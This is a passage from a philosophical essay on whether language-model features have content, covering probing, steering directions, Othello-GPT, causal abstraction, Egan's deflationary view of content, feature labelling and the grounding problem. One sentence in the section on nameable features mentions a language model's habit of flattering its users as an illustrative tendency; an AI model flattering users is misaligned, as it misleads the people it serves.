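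To test for misrepresentation, researchers instead change the activations so that the probes give the true value of Z, and check whether the output improves. Suppose that BERT wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. Changing the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun should then make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

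This test bears directly on the disjunction problem. Take two networks in which D fires on exactly the same passages, and measure how badly each predicts the next word before and after researchers turn D down. The figures, in bits per word, are invented:

| Passages on which D fires | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First network, dogs | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| First network, wolves | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Second network, dogs | 3.0 | 3.6 |
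| Second network, wolves | 3.4 | 3.8 |

In the first network, D's firing on passages about wolves does harm, and turning it down helps. By Harding's definition, D misrepresents those passages as being about dogs. In the second network, the same firings are useful, so there is no error to correct. "Dogs or wolves" is then the better description of what D contributes.

However, the test works only if researchers decide what to hold fixed. Suppose an edit lowers the probability that a passage is about dogs from 95% to 60%. Keeping the probability of "dogs or wolves" the same would require raising the probability of wolves by 35 points, so no edit can hold both fixed and meet Harding's requirement for both properties. Harding expects researchers to relax the requirement in practice and accepts that representation will be a matter of degree, with a threshold that depends on what they want to explain.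 This makes the criteria usable, but whether something counts as a representation then depends partly on researchers' interests, which causal theories had tried to leave out.

### Information without use

Experiments have repeatedly found that a network can carry information it does not use. The oldest experiments studied small models that nobody would choose today, but the distinctions they introduced are still current.

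John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019. They assigned every word an arbitrary label and trained probes to predict it, which a probe could do only by memorising which word had which label. On one layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe and a small neural network both identified parts of speech with about 97% accuracy. On the arbitrary labels, the linear probe reached about 71% and the neural network about 93%. The neural network's success with parts of speech is therefore weaker evidence than the linear probe's about how ELMo organises grammar, since the neural network could have memorised those labels too.

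Control tasks show what the probe contributes, but not whether the model uses what the probe finds. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in *Amnesic Probing* (2021). They repeatedly removed from BERT's activations whatever a linear classifier could use to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. Probe accuracy for a property did not correlate with how much BERT's predictions depended on that property.

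Sparse autoencoders have a related problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted them to transformers with random weights, and an automated method for labelling features gave scores similar to those for trained models. Since random layers preserve much of the structure of text, a feature may fire reliably on a particular word even if the transformer has not been trained. The trained models did have more features that were not tied to a single token. But a good label score is evidence that a feature covaries with the input, and a network can have many such features without any recruitment in Dretske's sense.

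More recently, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared information and use within a single layer by asking whether the direction that best detects a concept is also the one that best changes the model's behaviour. The two directions might differ. Suppose that a layer has two numbers. Positive sentiment raises only the first, but the length of the passage raises both equally. The best probe for sentiment subtracts the second number from the first, because this cancels the effect of length. But the second number has nothing to do with sentiment, so raising the first number alone would be a more natural way to change what the model treats as the sentiment.

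In general, let Δμ be the difference between the average activations for the two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and Σ the covariance of the activations within each class. The direction Σ⁻¹Δμ separates the classes best under standard assumptions, while Δμ is the direction along which their averages differ. Sadeghi and Becker constructed a series of directions between these two,

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

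which move towards Δμ as λ increases. They tested the directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, from Meta, Alibaba and Google. To keep the comparison fair, they set each direction's strength so that it disturbed the models' predictions on neutral text equally.

In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to Δμ than the best probe was. The pattern held in 59 of 60 cases when Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at other layers. The exact best direction for steering was less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had an effect 27% to 56% stronger than that of Δμ, but this advantage shrank or vanished when the probe and the steering used matched texts. Sadeghi and Becker calculated these directions by formula, and probes trained in the usual way may differ from them.

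Steering did change the models' behaviour, so these results don't show that the models ignore truthfulness or sentiment. The difficulty is in identifying the vehicle. The direction that a probe finds may include a correction for irrelevant variation, as in the example with length. If a theory requires both information and use, we can't assume that one direction will be best for both.

### Othello-GPT

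The best-known case in which a probe and an intervention agree comes from the board game Othello. Players place discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the whole position. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on lists of moves, including 20 million games generated by a program that chose legal moves at random. The network learned to predict the next move from only the names of the squares played so far, in order, without being given the rules or a picture of the board.

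After training on the generated games, the network's top prediction was illegal about 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it had not simply memorised games, the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one specific opening move, a quarter of all possible games. The error rate on the full range of games was still only about 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes that were small neural networks were wrong only 1.7% of the time, the figure Goldstein and Levinstein cite. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained copy of the network. An untrained network's activations also preserve much of the list of moves, so the probe was probably not working out the position by itself.

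To intervene, the researchers picked a square, adjusted the activations until the probe classified it as being in a different state, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. If the network used this information, its predictions should have matched the moves that were legal in the altered position. The intervention reduced the average number of errors, measured against the altered position, from 2.68 to 0.12. On positions that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network had never processed a game that led to those positions, so a stored association between game and reply can't explain the result.

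In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes do work well if they are trained to detect whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. The network encodes this directly, rather than whether the disc is black or white. To recover the colour, one has to combine ownership with whose turn it is, and a linear classifier fails at that for the same reason that it failed with the two negations earlier. Using ownership instead of colour, adding a direction to the activations was enough to change a disc's represented owner and the predicted moves. Black and white had seemed the obvious categories to the researchers, and a sufficiently flexible probe could recover them, but the network's own computation used different ones.

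The next correction came in 2024, when Adam Karvonen and other researchers reported evidence that the network works out the position using many local rules, each of which applies to a small part of the board, rather than one general procedure for turning over discs. This doesn't refute the claim that the network represents the board, since rules of thumb can produce a representation as well as a general procedure can. But it complicates the comparison with Ramsey's groove, because each square's feature looks like a receptor that responds to a handful of local patterns, while the features for all 64 squares together function as a model of the position.

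### Matching a network to a simpler causal model

The Othello experiments tested one square at a time, whereas causal abstraction can test whether a network carries out an entire computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a task from psychology. A child or a network receives two pairs, for example two shapes and two faces, and has to decide whether the relation is the same in both, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. A simple circuit solves the task with two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the shapes match, and B₂ is 1 if the faces match. The answer is yes if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

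Suppose that the shapes match and the faces don't, so that the circuit's answer is no. If one now sets B₂ to the value it would have had with matching faces, the answer changes to yes. Researchers can do the same to a network. They identify the part that supposedly corresponds to B₂, copy its activations from a run with matching faces, and check whether the network's answer changes too. The circuit is a causal abstraction of the network if every such intervention on the network has the effect that the circuit predicts. In symbols,

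τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L is the network and H is the circuit. Each intervention i on the network corresponds to an intervention ω(i) on the circuit, and τ translates the network's state into the circuit's variables. Running the network under i and then translating its state with τ must give the same result as running the circuit under ω(i).

When Geiger and other researchers tried this on a trained network in 2024, no group of neurons corresponded to the circuit's variables. They found a match only after rotating the activation space, so the vehicles were directions spread over many neurons.

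Geiger and colleagues argue that such a match can justify the claim that the network uses a state as a representation. B₂ correlates perfectly with whether the faces match, and the circuit needs its value to answer correctly. Setting B₂ to 0 when both faces are smiling makes it misrepresent them, and the circuit gives the wrong answer. B₂ meets all three of Harding's criteria because of its place in the circuit, and whatever corresponds to it in the network inherits its content. This answers Ramsey better than recruitment alone does, because it shows how the state contributes to solving the task.

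The argument assumes that the inputs and outputs already have content. If the inputs were not about faces, B₂ would indicate only that two inputs were equal. Geiger and colleagues make this assumption openly to simplify the discussion, and it is harmless when the aim is to explain a computation. But under this assumption, causal abstraction explains only how a network's internal states get content from its inputs and outputs. It does not explain how the network gets any content in the first place, which is much of what a causal theory was supposed to explain for a text-trained model.

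The disjunction problem arises here too, with circuits in place of causes. Suppose a network matches the circuit except for one pair of different faces, which it treats as the same. This seems to be an error, but the network would perfectly match a more complicated circuit with that exception built in, and by that standard it would never misrepresent anything. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler circuit may still explain more, perhaps because the larger system tends to correct the mistake. If so, matching alone does not determine what counts as an error.

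Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that if any translation is allowed, then under fairly mild assumptions every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. The required translations are extremely convoluted, and the researchers struggled to find them in practice even though they knew they existed. It therefore matters which translations a theory allows. One response is to allow only simple ones, such as rotations, but this might exclude real vehicles, because researchers have found at least one small network that stores sequences nonlinearly.

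Geiger and colleagues prefer to judge a translation by whether it helps predict what the system will do in new cases. If a child really has something like B₂, then the child should also succeed when up and down arrows replace the faces. They report that matches found with linear translations have helped predict how language models behave on variants of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira instead of dollars. A convoluted translation fitted to one set of inputs would give little reason to expect successful predictions on such variants. This standard is sensible, and it explains why the Othello result on unreachable positions was so persuasive.

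### What an intervention leaves open

Suppose D passes every test of use. Turning it down makes the model worse at predicting passages about dogs, turning it up makes "leash" more probable, and a simple causal model predicts both effects. These results would show that D affects the network's output and that the probe had not found a mere by-product, but they would not yet show that D is about dogs.

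The effect of setting D to some value depends on the rest of the network's state and the weights of the later layers, not on what would normally have given D that value. A second network could have the same later layers but different earlier ones, so that its D normally fires on passages about furniture. Interventions that put both networks into the same state at D's layer would produce the same later activations and outputs, even though D covaries with dogs in one network and with furniture in the other. The second network would predict text badly, which is why Shea and Harding consider success as well as effects. But judging success means looking at the passages again, and so at what normally causes D to fire.

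Even if we know both the causes and the effects of an internal state, there may be several candidates for its content. In Othello-GPT, changing the internal state for one square changes the predicted moves in the right way. That state might stand for a disc on a board, although the program that generated the games needed no physical board. It might also stand for the square's status under the rules, or for a complicated property of the list of moves. These coincide in every game, so no intervention on the activations will separate them. Vafa and colleagues (2025) drew a more practical distinction between the full position and the set of legal moves. When they fine-tuned networks to reconstruct Othello boards, the reconstructed boards often contained wrong discs but allowed exactly the same next moves as the true position. For those networks, at least, the set of legal moves may be a better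 description of what training had made them track than the positions of the discs.

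## Content as an explanatory gloss and the status of feature labels

Frances Egan would expect the experiments on Othello-GPT to be compatible with several candidate contents. On her view, no relation between a system and the world singles out one of them, and theorists choose the content that suits what they are trying to explain. She developed this view for theories of vision and movement in *How to think about mental content* (2014) and defended it at book length in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (Orlandi, 2026) describes Egan's position as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism. Egan thinks that vehicles are real and have effects, but that their everyday content is an explanatory gloss.

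### Theory and gloss

One of Egan's examples is a filter in David Marr's theory of early vision. The filter smooths the light intensities across the retinal image and calculates how sharply they change from point to point. It would compute the same mathematical function if it were part of an auditory system. In our environment, sharp changes that coincide at several scales usually correspond to the boundaries of objects, so computing this function helps an animal see.

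Egan considers that explanation already complete. Her "theory proper" includes the function, the algorithm, the structures that carry it out, and facts about the normal environment, such as reliable covariation between internal states and things outside. A theorist who adds that some structure represents an edge is supplying a gloss, which connects the mathematics to the ability that needed explaining. Egan therefore accepts the correlations that causal theorists measure and denies only that they determine content.

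Egan's argument in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* relies on cases where several contents fit equally well. A frog snaps at flies, and the internal state that triggers the snap covaries with flies, frog food and small dark moving things. Egan says that someone explaining the frog's place in its environment will probably choose "fly", while someone explaining how its visual system works might prefer "small dark moving thing".

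She also imagines a visual mechanism whose states covary with edges on Earth, and an exact duplicate on a planet where light behaves differently and the same states covary with shadows. A textbook for both planets could describe the mechanism as representing "edgedows", a category that covers edges and shadows. This category is as scientifically respectable as "edge", but less useful to readers on Earth.

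On this account, error is relative to a task. If a shadow in poor light triggers the state that theorists gloss as "edge", the filter has computed its usual function, but the animal has failed to see what is there. Similarly, D's firing on a story about an invented dog is not an error if the task is to predict the story's next word, but it is an error if somebody is using the model to find reports of real dogs.

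### A network that adds

Research on a small network gives an example of a theory without a gloss. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so totals start again from 0 after 112, as hours do on a clock. Trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, the network eventually answered nearly all the others correctly.

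The network's input weights convert a number a into points on several circles, with coordinates cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), where w_k = 2πk/113. The frequency k is the number of times the sequence from 0 to 112 goes round the circle. The middle of the network then adds the angles for the two inputs. If α stands for the first angle, w_k a, and β for the second, w_k b, it uses the identity

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

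and the matching one for sines. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds lengths along a line. Rotation has the advantage that it wraps round by itself.

For each possible answer c, the output weights add up cos(w_k(a + b − c)) over the frequencies. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. This network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would not separate the answers clearly. At frequency 14, an answer that is too large by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. With all five frequencies weighted equally, that wrong answer scores about 1.4, while the right one scores 5. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, performance fell to chance. Removing the other frequencies improved it slightly.

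The network's weights and activations would be the same whatever the 113 tokens stood for. If they stood for positions of a dial, the network would compute where the dial ends up after two turns, and if they stood for days in a 113-day cycle, it would compute dates. In Egan's terms, its states have the same mathematical content in each case, while the dial and the calendar belong to the gloss.

Researchers can also argue about which algorithm a network uses without settling what its numbers represent. Some networks trained on modular addition seemed to use a different method, averaging the two points on a circle instead of adding their angles. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both methods are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm.

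However, mathematical content may be open to the same doubts as everyday content. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir considers an electrical gate whose output is high unless both inputs are low. The gate computes OR if high voltage stands for 1, and AND if low voltage does. Shagrir describes one way of connecting the gate to sensors and an arm in which OR explains the arm's movements, and another in which AND does. He suggests that what the voltages represent determines which function the gate computes.

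Networks that do arithmetic have the same ambiguity. A network that adds modulo 4 also multiplies modulo 5, if one reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as the powers 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³, which are 1, 2, 4 and 3 modulo 5. The sum 1 + 2 = 3 then becomes the product 2 × 4 = 8, which is 3 modulo 5. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a transformer trained to multiply modulo a prime uses this correspondence to turn multiplication into addition. An adding network and a multiplying one may therefore differ only in how tokens are assigned to numbers.

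Facchin (2021) also argues, in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, that mathematical contents are not determinate. Egan could respond by moving them into the gloss, so that the theory describes only causal structure. This would give up part of her account of computation, but it would not help a realist, who thinks that "dogs" belongs in the theory. Shagrir's alternative would help the realist more, because if everyday content determines which function a system computes, a theory that specifies the function already depends on that content.

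### How researchers label features

Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, survey methods for labeling features. Usually, a person or a second language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description, such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". Researchers often score the description as Bills and colleagues did. Another model, called the simulator, predicts the feature's activations from the description, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

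In 2023, Bills and colleagues applied this method to GPT-2 XL, using GPT-4 to write the descriptions. Scores were low, and only about 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons (0.3%) scored 0.8 or more. Single neurons are hard to label because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers now label the features that sparse autoencoders find instead.

Feldhus and Kopf list further problems. Descriptions are often too general, and they change with the wording of the request and the model that writes them. A high score may reflect the simulator's skill at guessing patterns more than the quality of the description. The method also neglects weak activations, and a different collection of text might lead to a different label.

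Many of the alternatives to simulation also test only what activates a feature, for example by asking a model to pick out the passages on which the feature fires. Other tests intervene on the feature and check whether the description fits the resulting change in output. In 2025, Yoav Gur-Arieh and other researchers used steering to show that labels based on activating passages often failed to capture a feature's effect on output. Labels based on the words a feature promotes captured this effect better, and combining the two kinds of evidence worked best overall.

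### Three claims about feature D

A researcher who labels D "dogs" may be claiming that passages about dogs trigger it, that it makes the model predict words to do with dogs, or that it represents passages as being about dogs. One of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose that most of the passages about dogs in the training data were chatty posts by dog owners, and that later layers use D only to make words such as "my" and "our" more probable.

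| Claim about D | How to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Passages about dogs trigger it | compare its firings with the topics of passages | true: it fires on 90% of them |
| It makes words to do with dogs more probable | turn it up and observe the output | false: it favours "my" and "our", but not "leash" or "bark" |
| It represents passages as being about dogs | apply a theory of content | depends on the theory |

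The label "dogs" would score well with the simulator, which checks only what triggers D. But on Shea's account, D represents that the passage is a personal post, because that is the condition whose correlation with D explains the network's success. When D fires on an official breed standard, it therefore misrepresents the text, even though the text is about dogs.

Egan would not accept "dogs" either, because she requires a gloss to fit how the system uses a state. But several descriptions fit D's use, including "personal post", "the writer owns the animal" and "a word like 'my' is coming". Egan would expect the choice between them to depend on a researcher's purpose, whereas Shea would look for the one that explains the network's success most directly. In his replies to reviews of *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea summarises two of Egan's objections to his approach, that it includes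 a pragmatic element he had not recognised and that content plays no explanatory role in it.

Even a label that is right on all three counts would leave out much of what people want to know about a system's thoughts. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The system's attitude to the proposition also matters. A system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened, have one as a goal, or merely suppose one to reason about its consequences. Chalmers proposes "thought logging" as a long-term aim. This would be a running record of a system's most relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes, which a list of active features would not provide.

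Chalmers's distinction also affects what counts as an error. The word "dogs" by itself is neither true nor false. D's firing can be correct or mistaken only if somebody expands the label into a claim, such as "this passage is about dogs" or "the next sentence will mention a dog". One of these claims can be true while the other is false for the same passage, and no score for the bare label distinguishes them.

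### Networks without nameable features

Labelling every feature would fully describe what a network represents only if its features matched concepts that people can name. Critics call this assumption the strong feature hypothesis, on which networks compute with directions in their activations and each direction stands for one intelligible concept. Researchers have found many directions that respond to a recognisable topic and have a predictable effect when amplified, which is good evidence for a weaker hypothesis. But a network might compute with directions that nobody can name, or with structures that are not single directions at all.

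The network that adds modulo 113 illustrates the problem with labels. At frequency 14, it uses a direction whose value for the number a is proportional to cos(2π × 14a/113). The seven numbers that activate this direction most strongly are 0, 8, 16, 24, 89, 97 and 105. A labeller might notice the first four and write "multiples of 8". If firing means reaching at least 70% of the maximum, all 15 multiples of 8 from 0 to 112 make the direction fire, so the label has 100% recall. But 14 other numbers also make it fire, so the label's precision is only 52%. The formula describes the direction perfectly, but no everyday concept corresponds to it.

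Larger models also use circles. In 2024, Joshua Engels and other researchers found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use it for calculations about dates, so the vehicle in this case is a plane rather than a single direction.

Failing to find simple features in a network doesn't show that it has none. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use all frequencies at once, until *The Discrete-Log Clock* analysed one with a version of the Fourier transform suited to multiplication. Under that transform, its representation of the inputs was sparse and its neurons fell into clear groups by frequency, so the apparent disorder came from the earlier method of analysis.

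A more philosophical objection is that a feature can't explain understanding by itself. If the model understood dogs by activating feature D, one would still have to explain why activating D counts as understanding dogs. Adding another feature to interpret D would only repeat the problem. The explanation has to come from what the rest of the network does with D, so researchers who start with a list of labels may be working in the wrong order.

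Some accurate descriptions may correspond to no feature. Daniel Dennett recalled a programmer complaining that a rival chess program thought it should get its queen out early. This description helped predict the program's moves, but the program contained no such rule. The tendency resulted from many other rules together. A language model's habit of flattering its users might arise the same way. If so, neither a causal theory nor Egan's account could assign this content, because both need a vehicle to assign it to.

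### The realist reply

When researchers do find a feature they can name, realists can argue that the label is more than a convenience. Researchers named one feature "Golden Gate Bridge" because of what activated it, and when Anthropic amplified that feature, the model brought up the bridge. If the label merely reflected the researchers' interests, they can say, its success in predicting the effect of a new intervention would be a coincidence.

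Egan can accept that the label picks out something real, because she holds that vehicles are as real as genes. The feature is in fact correlated with text about the bridge, and it affects the output through its connections. Together, the correlation and the connections can be used to predict what happens when somebody amplifies the feature, and the label is shorthand for both. Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, calls correlated variables of this kind "objective determinants of content, not content itself". She and realists disagree about whether these variables determine content fully or only in combination with the theorist's purposes.

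Egan was replying to Mace and Roskies, who argue in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* that nobody can identify the vehicles without first assigning content. Neuroscientists look for activity that correlates with a stimulus or an action, provisionally treat that activity as representing it, and then revise both the content and their view of which activity carries it. Egan answers that a provisional content can guide the search without being part of the finished theory.

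This answer works well for a probe. Researchers need passages labelled "dogs" to find the direction, but afterwards they can record it as a list of numbers and study its effects without the label. The answer is less convincing for a sparse autoencoder if researchers choose the size of its dictionary by how easily they can name the resulting features. Their interests would then affect which vehicles they recognise, as well as what they call them. Mace and Roskies suspect that Egan's position will collapse into either pragmatism or realism about both vehicles and content.

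In the comments on Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a reader objects that calling something a "prey-catching mechanism" is already an interpretation. Egan replies that theorists describe the ability they want to explain in terms of content, but their explanation need not mention content. This is easier to accept for a text-trained model's success at prediction, because one can describe that success by the probabilities the model gives to tokens, without mentioning what the tokens mean. Explaining why the model answers questions about dogs correctly is more like Egan's own cases, because the description of the ability already refers to dogs.

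*Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) argues, against Egan, that content is a genuine part of the explanation in some areas of cognitive neuroscience. The comparable claim about a network would be that its function, its mechanism and the relevant correlations leave some facts about its success unexplained.

### Labels in the model's own words

Some methods come close to deriving a label from the model itself, which might seem less like an outsider's gloss. Feldhus and Kopf describe work by Elhelo and Geva (2025), who translated the weights of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, into mappings from words to words. These mappings can show, for example, how strongly a head connects countries to their capitals. One could likewise use the output weights to list the words that D promotes directly. That list would depend on the network's weights rather than on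 anyone's reading of the passages, but it would be evidence about D's effects, not yet about its content.

Researchers might instead turn D up and ask the model what it is thinking about. If the answer were "dogs", D might simply have made that word more probable everywhere, including in answers to questions about geography. In the example with owners' posts, the answer "personal posts" would suggest that the model can use D to describe the sort of text it is processing, because D makes "my" and "our" more probable but not "personal" or "posts".

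Even so, the model learned the phrase "personal posts" from human writing, and somebody would have to decide whether the phrase describes D correctly. Deciding this requires the theory of content that the model's answer was supposed to replace. The answer would also be a gloss, but it would have a causal connection to D that a researcher's label lacks.

### What would settle the dispute

Egan and her opponents could agree on every activation and every effect of an intervention, so no single experiment will settle their dispute. But they expect different results from further research.

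If Egan is right, researchers who want to explain different abilities will keep choosing different labels for the same feature, even when they have the same measurements. A full account of the mechanism and its environment will also predict the network's behaviour just as well without the labels. If people made better predictions with labels, that would not count against her view, since she thinks one purpose of a gloss is to help theorists keep track of a complicated process.

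A realist should expect some rule, stated without words such as "means" or "represents", to select one content for each feature regardless of what the researcher wants to explain. Researchers could test a proposed rule by fixing it in advance and having several teams with different aims apply it to the same features. Each team would predict which firings will make the model's output worse on new kinds of text. If the teams chose the same contents and their predictions succeeded, Egan would lose her main reason for thinking that the choice of content must depend on the researcher's purposes. She could still ask why anyone should call the selected condition "content" and not just the correlation that explains the network's success. Ramsey makes a similar complaint about receptors.

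The rules proposed so far can select different contents for D, as Egan would predict. But D is a made-up feature, and nobody appears to have applied several of these theories to the same real feature.

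## Whether information about the world passes through human writing

Dogs affect a text-trained model only through what people write, so whether feature D can be about dogs depends partly on whether information about dogs passes through that writing to the model. According to Dretske's Xerox principle, if A carries the information that B, and B carries the information that C, then A carries the information that C. For example, a good photocopy of a good photocopy carries the information on the original page.

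The principle follows from Dretske's requirement of certainty. If P(B | A) = 1 and P(C | B) = 1, then A does not occur without B, or B without C, so P(C | A) = 1. The same reasoning applies to a chain with any number of links. If a feature fired only when a passage said it had rained, and passages said so only when it had, the feature's firing would carry information about the weather, however many witnesses, reporters and editors stood in between.

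A passage saying that it rained does not guarantee that it did, because people also write this in novels, in lies and by mistake. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that a word's occurrence is often unconnected with the presence of what it refers to, since people write about absent, future, possible and fictional things. If some passages say that it rained on a day when it did not, the probability of rain given such a passage is below 1, so on Dretske's definition even the true reports carry no information about rain.

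Dretske could treat some circumstances, such as the writer's honesty, as channel conditions and hold them fixed. But training data also contain many novels, which are not failed attempts to report facts, so excluding them would be as arbitrary as excluding wolves. The chain might hold for a narrower condition, such as an entry in a weather station's log, but even logs contain errors, and the feature would have to fire only on such entries.

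### From rain to a report to a feature

A graded chain requires only that each link raise the probability of the one before. Let W be the condition that it rained in a certain town on a certain day, T the condition that a passage about that day says it rained, and F the firing of a feature on that passage. In this invented example, it rains on 30% of days, and the other probabilities are:

P(T | W) = 0.9 and P(T | not W) = 0.05,

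P(F | T) = 0.98 and P(F | not T) = 0.01.

The weather affects the feature only through what the passage says. The feature therefore fires on 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 88.3% of passages about rainy days, and on 0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5.85% of passages about dry ones. By Bayes' theorem,

P(W | F) = (0.3 × 0.883) / (0.3 × 0.883 + 0.7 × 0.0585) ≈ 0.87.

The firing raises the probability of rain from 0.30 to about 0.87, so some information about the weather does pass through the writing.

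The Xerox principle no longer holds, however. The probability of a report given the firing is 0.977, the probability of rain given a report is 0.885, and the probability of rain given the firing is 0.866. If the threshold is 0.88, the feature carries the information that the passage reports rain, and the passage carries the information that it rained, but the feature does not carry the information that it rained.

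| Condition | Probability before the firing | Probability after it | Rate at which the condition triggers the feature | Mutual information with the feature (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the passage says it rained (T) | 0.305 | 0.977 | 98% | 0.79 |
| it rained (W) | 0.300 | 0.866 | 88.3% | 0.51 |

A rule that selects the condition the feature carries the most information about therefore selects the text. Different numbers could not make it select the rain instead, because a feature that depends on the weather only through the report cannot carry more information about the weather than about the report (the data-processing inequality). Comparing success rates, as Rupert does, would also select the report, because the rate for rainy days is an average of the feature's rates with and without a report. More reliable reporters would narrow the gap, and perfectly reliable ones would produce a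 tie.

This does not yet show that the feature is about the text. As with the brain area for faces, the same rule would make a person's visual states about retinal images, so anyone who thinks those states can be about dogs has to reject the rule or add to it.

### Several reports of the same rain

The example also gives the network only one report. Suppose three people write about the same day, and that once the weather is settled, what one of them writes has no bearing on what the others write. Each report of rain multiplies the odds of rain by 0.9/0.05 = 18. The odds start at 3 to 7, so three reports raise them to

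(3/7) × 18³ ≈ 2,499 to 1,

which is a probability of about 0.9996. After one report it is only 0.885.

Now suppose a feature fires when at least two of the three writers report rain. It carries about 0.78 bits of information about the rain but only 0.56 about any single report, because the writers make different mistakes about the same weather. A network that pools many texts may therefore track their common source better than it tracks any one of them.

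Someone who favours text conditions can reply, correctly, that the feature correlates perfectly with the condition that at least two reports say it rained. It carries about 0.88 bits about that condition, which is as much as it could carry about anything. But the condition covers four combinations of reports, and the obvious thing they have in common is that each makes rain very probable. Rain explains why grouping them is useful for the network. However, a theory that uses only the strength of correlations cannot appeal to this argument, because it is about explanation.

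The philosopher Dan Ryder made such explanations the basis of a theory of content in 2004. He called it SINBAD, for "set of interacting backpropagating dendrites", after a model of how cells in the cerebral cortex learn. In the model, a cell's dendrites, the branches through which it receives signals, get different inputs, and each adjusts its connections until its output matches the output of the others. If one branch receives signals produced by barking and another receives signals produced by a certain shape, they can match reliably only if something makes the barking and the shape occur together. Ryder holds that the cell represents the source of the correlation that led its branches to agree, which in this case is dogs. If a fox later makes the cell fire, the cell misrepresents the fox as a dog, because foxes played no part in bringing the branches into agreement.

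This is a promising answer to the problem of distance. An image on the retina does not explain why barking goes with a certain shape, so it is not the content, however well it correlates with the cell's activity. A language model has no dendrites, but learning to predict one part of a text from another may have a similar effect. Wet streets, umbrellas and cancelled matches occur together in writing largely because of rain, and a variable that responds to whatever they share would help predict all of them. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest, more ambitiously, that a capable model might form hypotheses about the processes that produced its text, as scientists do about things too small to see. They acknowledge that direct evidence for this is limited.

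Fiction is less of a problem for this theory than for Dretske's. Novelists put umbrellas in their rainy scenes because they know what rain is like, so real rain is also a source of that correlation. The novel transmits information about rain in general, not that it rained on a particular day.

Copied errors are a greater threat. If two of the three writers copied the other, three reports of rain would leave the probability of rain at 0.885. Even if this happened on only a fifth of days, and the writers were independent on the rest, three reports of rain would raise the probability to only about 0.97. On Ryder's theory, the copied report explains the agreement between copies, so a feature tuned to that agreement would represent the report rather than the rain. Ruyant notes in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that developers remove duplicated paragraphs from training data. This removes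 exact copies but would leave a mistake that many people have put in their own words.

### The octopus and the vector grounding problem

The best-known argument that meaning cannot be learned from text alone is a thought experiment that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. Two English speakers on separate islands exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, which knows no English, listens in and learns the statistical patterns in their messages. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the speakers in the other's place. It may reply plausibly to a message about coconuts, but Bender and Koller argue that it cannot connect the word with coconuts.

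They also predicted that the octopus would fail if someone asked it how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reply that language models often answer this sort of question plausibly. The prediction about behaviour therefore looks wrong, but a plausible answer does not show that the internal states that produce it are about coconuts.

The octopus receives information in the graded sense, since a message about rain makes rain on the island more probable. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that the octopus carries information about the catapult, but think it unclear whether it represents one. They give two replies to the charge that a text-trained model has no causal connection with the world. First, cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing causes activations, so there is a long causal chain from cats to activations. Second,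 a causal theory has to allow for more than simple chains from object to state. In Stampe's example, a barometer represents a coming storm, although the storm does not cause the reading, since a fall in air pressure causes both.

These replies refute the claim that there is no connection. But the chain from cats to activations also includes writers' beliefs, editors' decisions and words, and the replies don't determine which part of it is the content.

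Coelho Mollo and Millière call the underlying difficulty the vector grounding problem. An older version of the problem was how the symbols a program manipulates could mean anything except to the people who use the program. The same question arises for the vectors, or lists of numbers, that language models compute with. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the connection that matters is referential grounding, which links a representation to the thing it represents. They distinguish this from connections between representations, such as a link between the word "football" and a stored image of a pitch.

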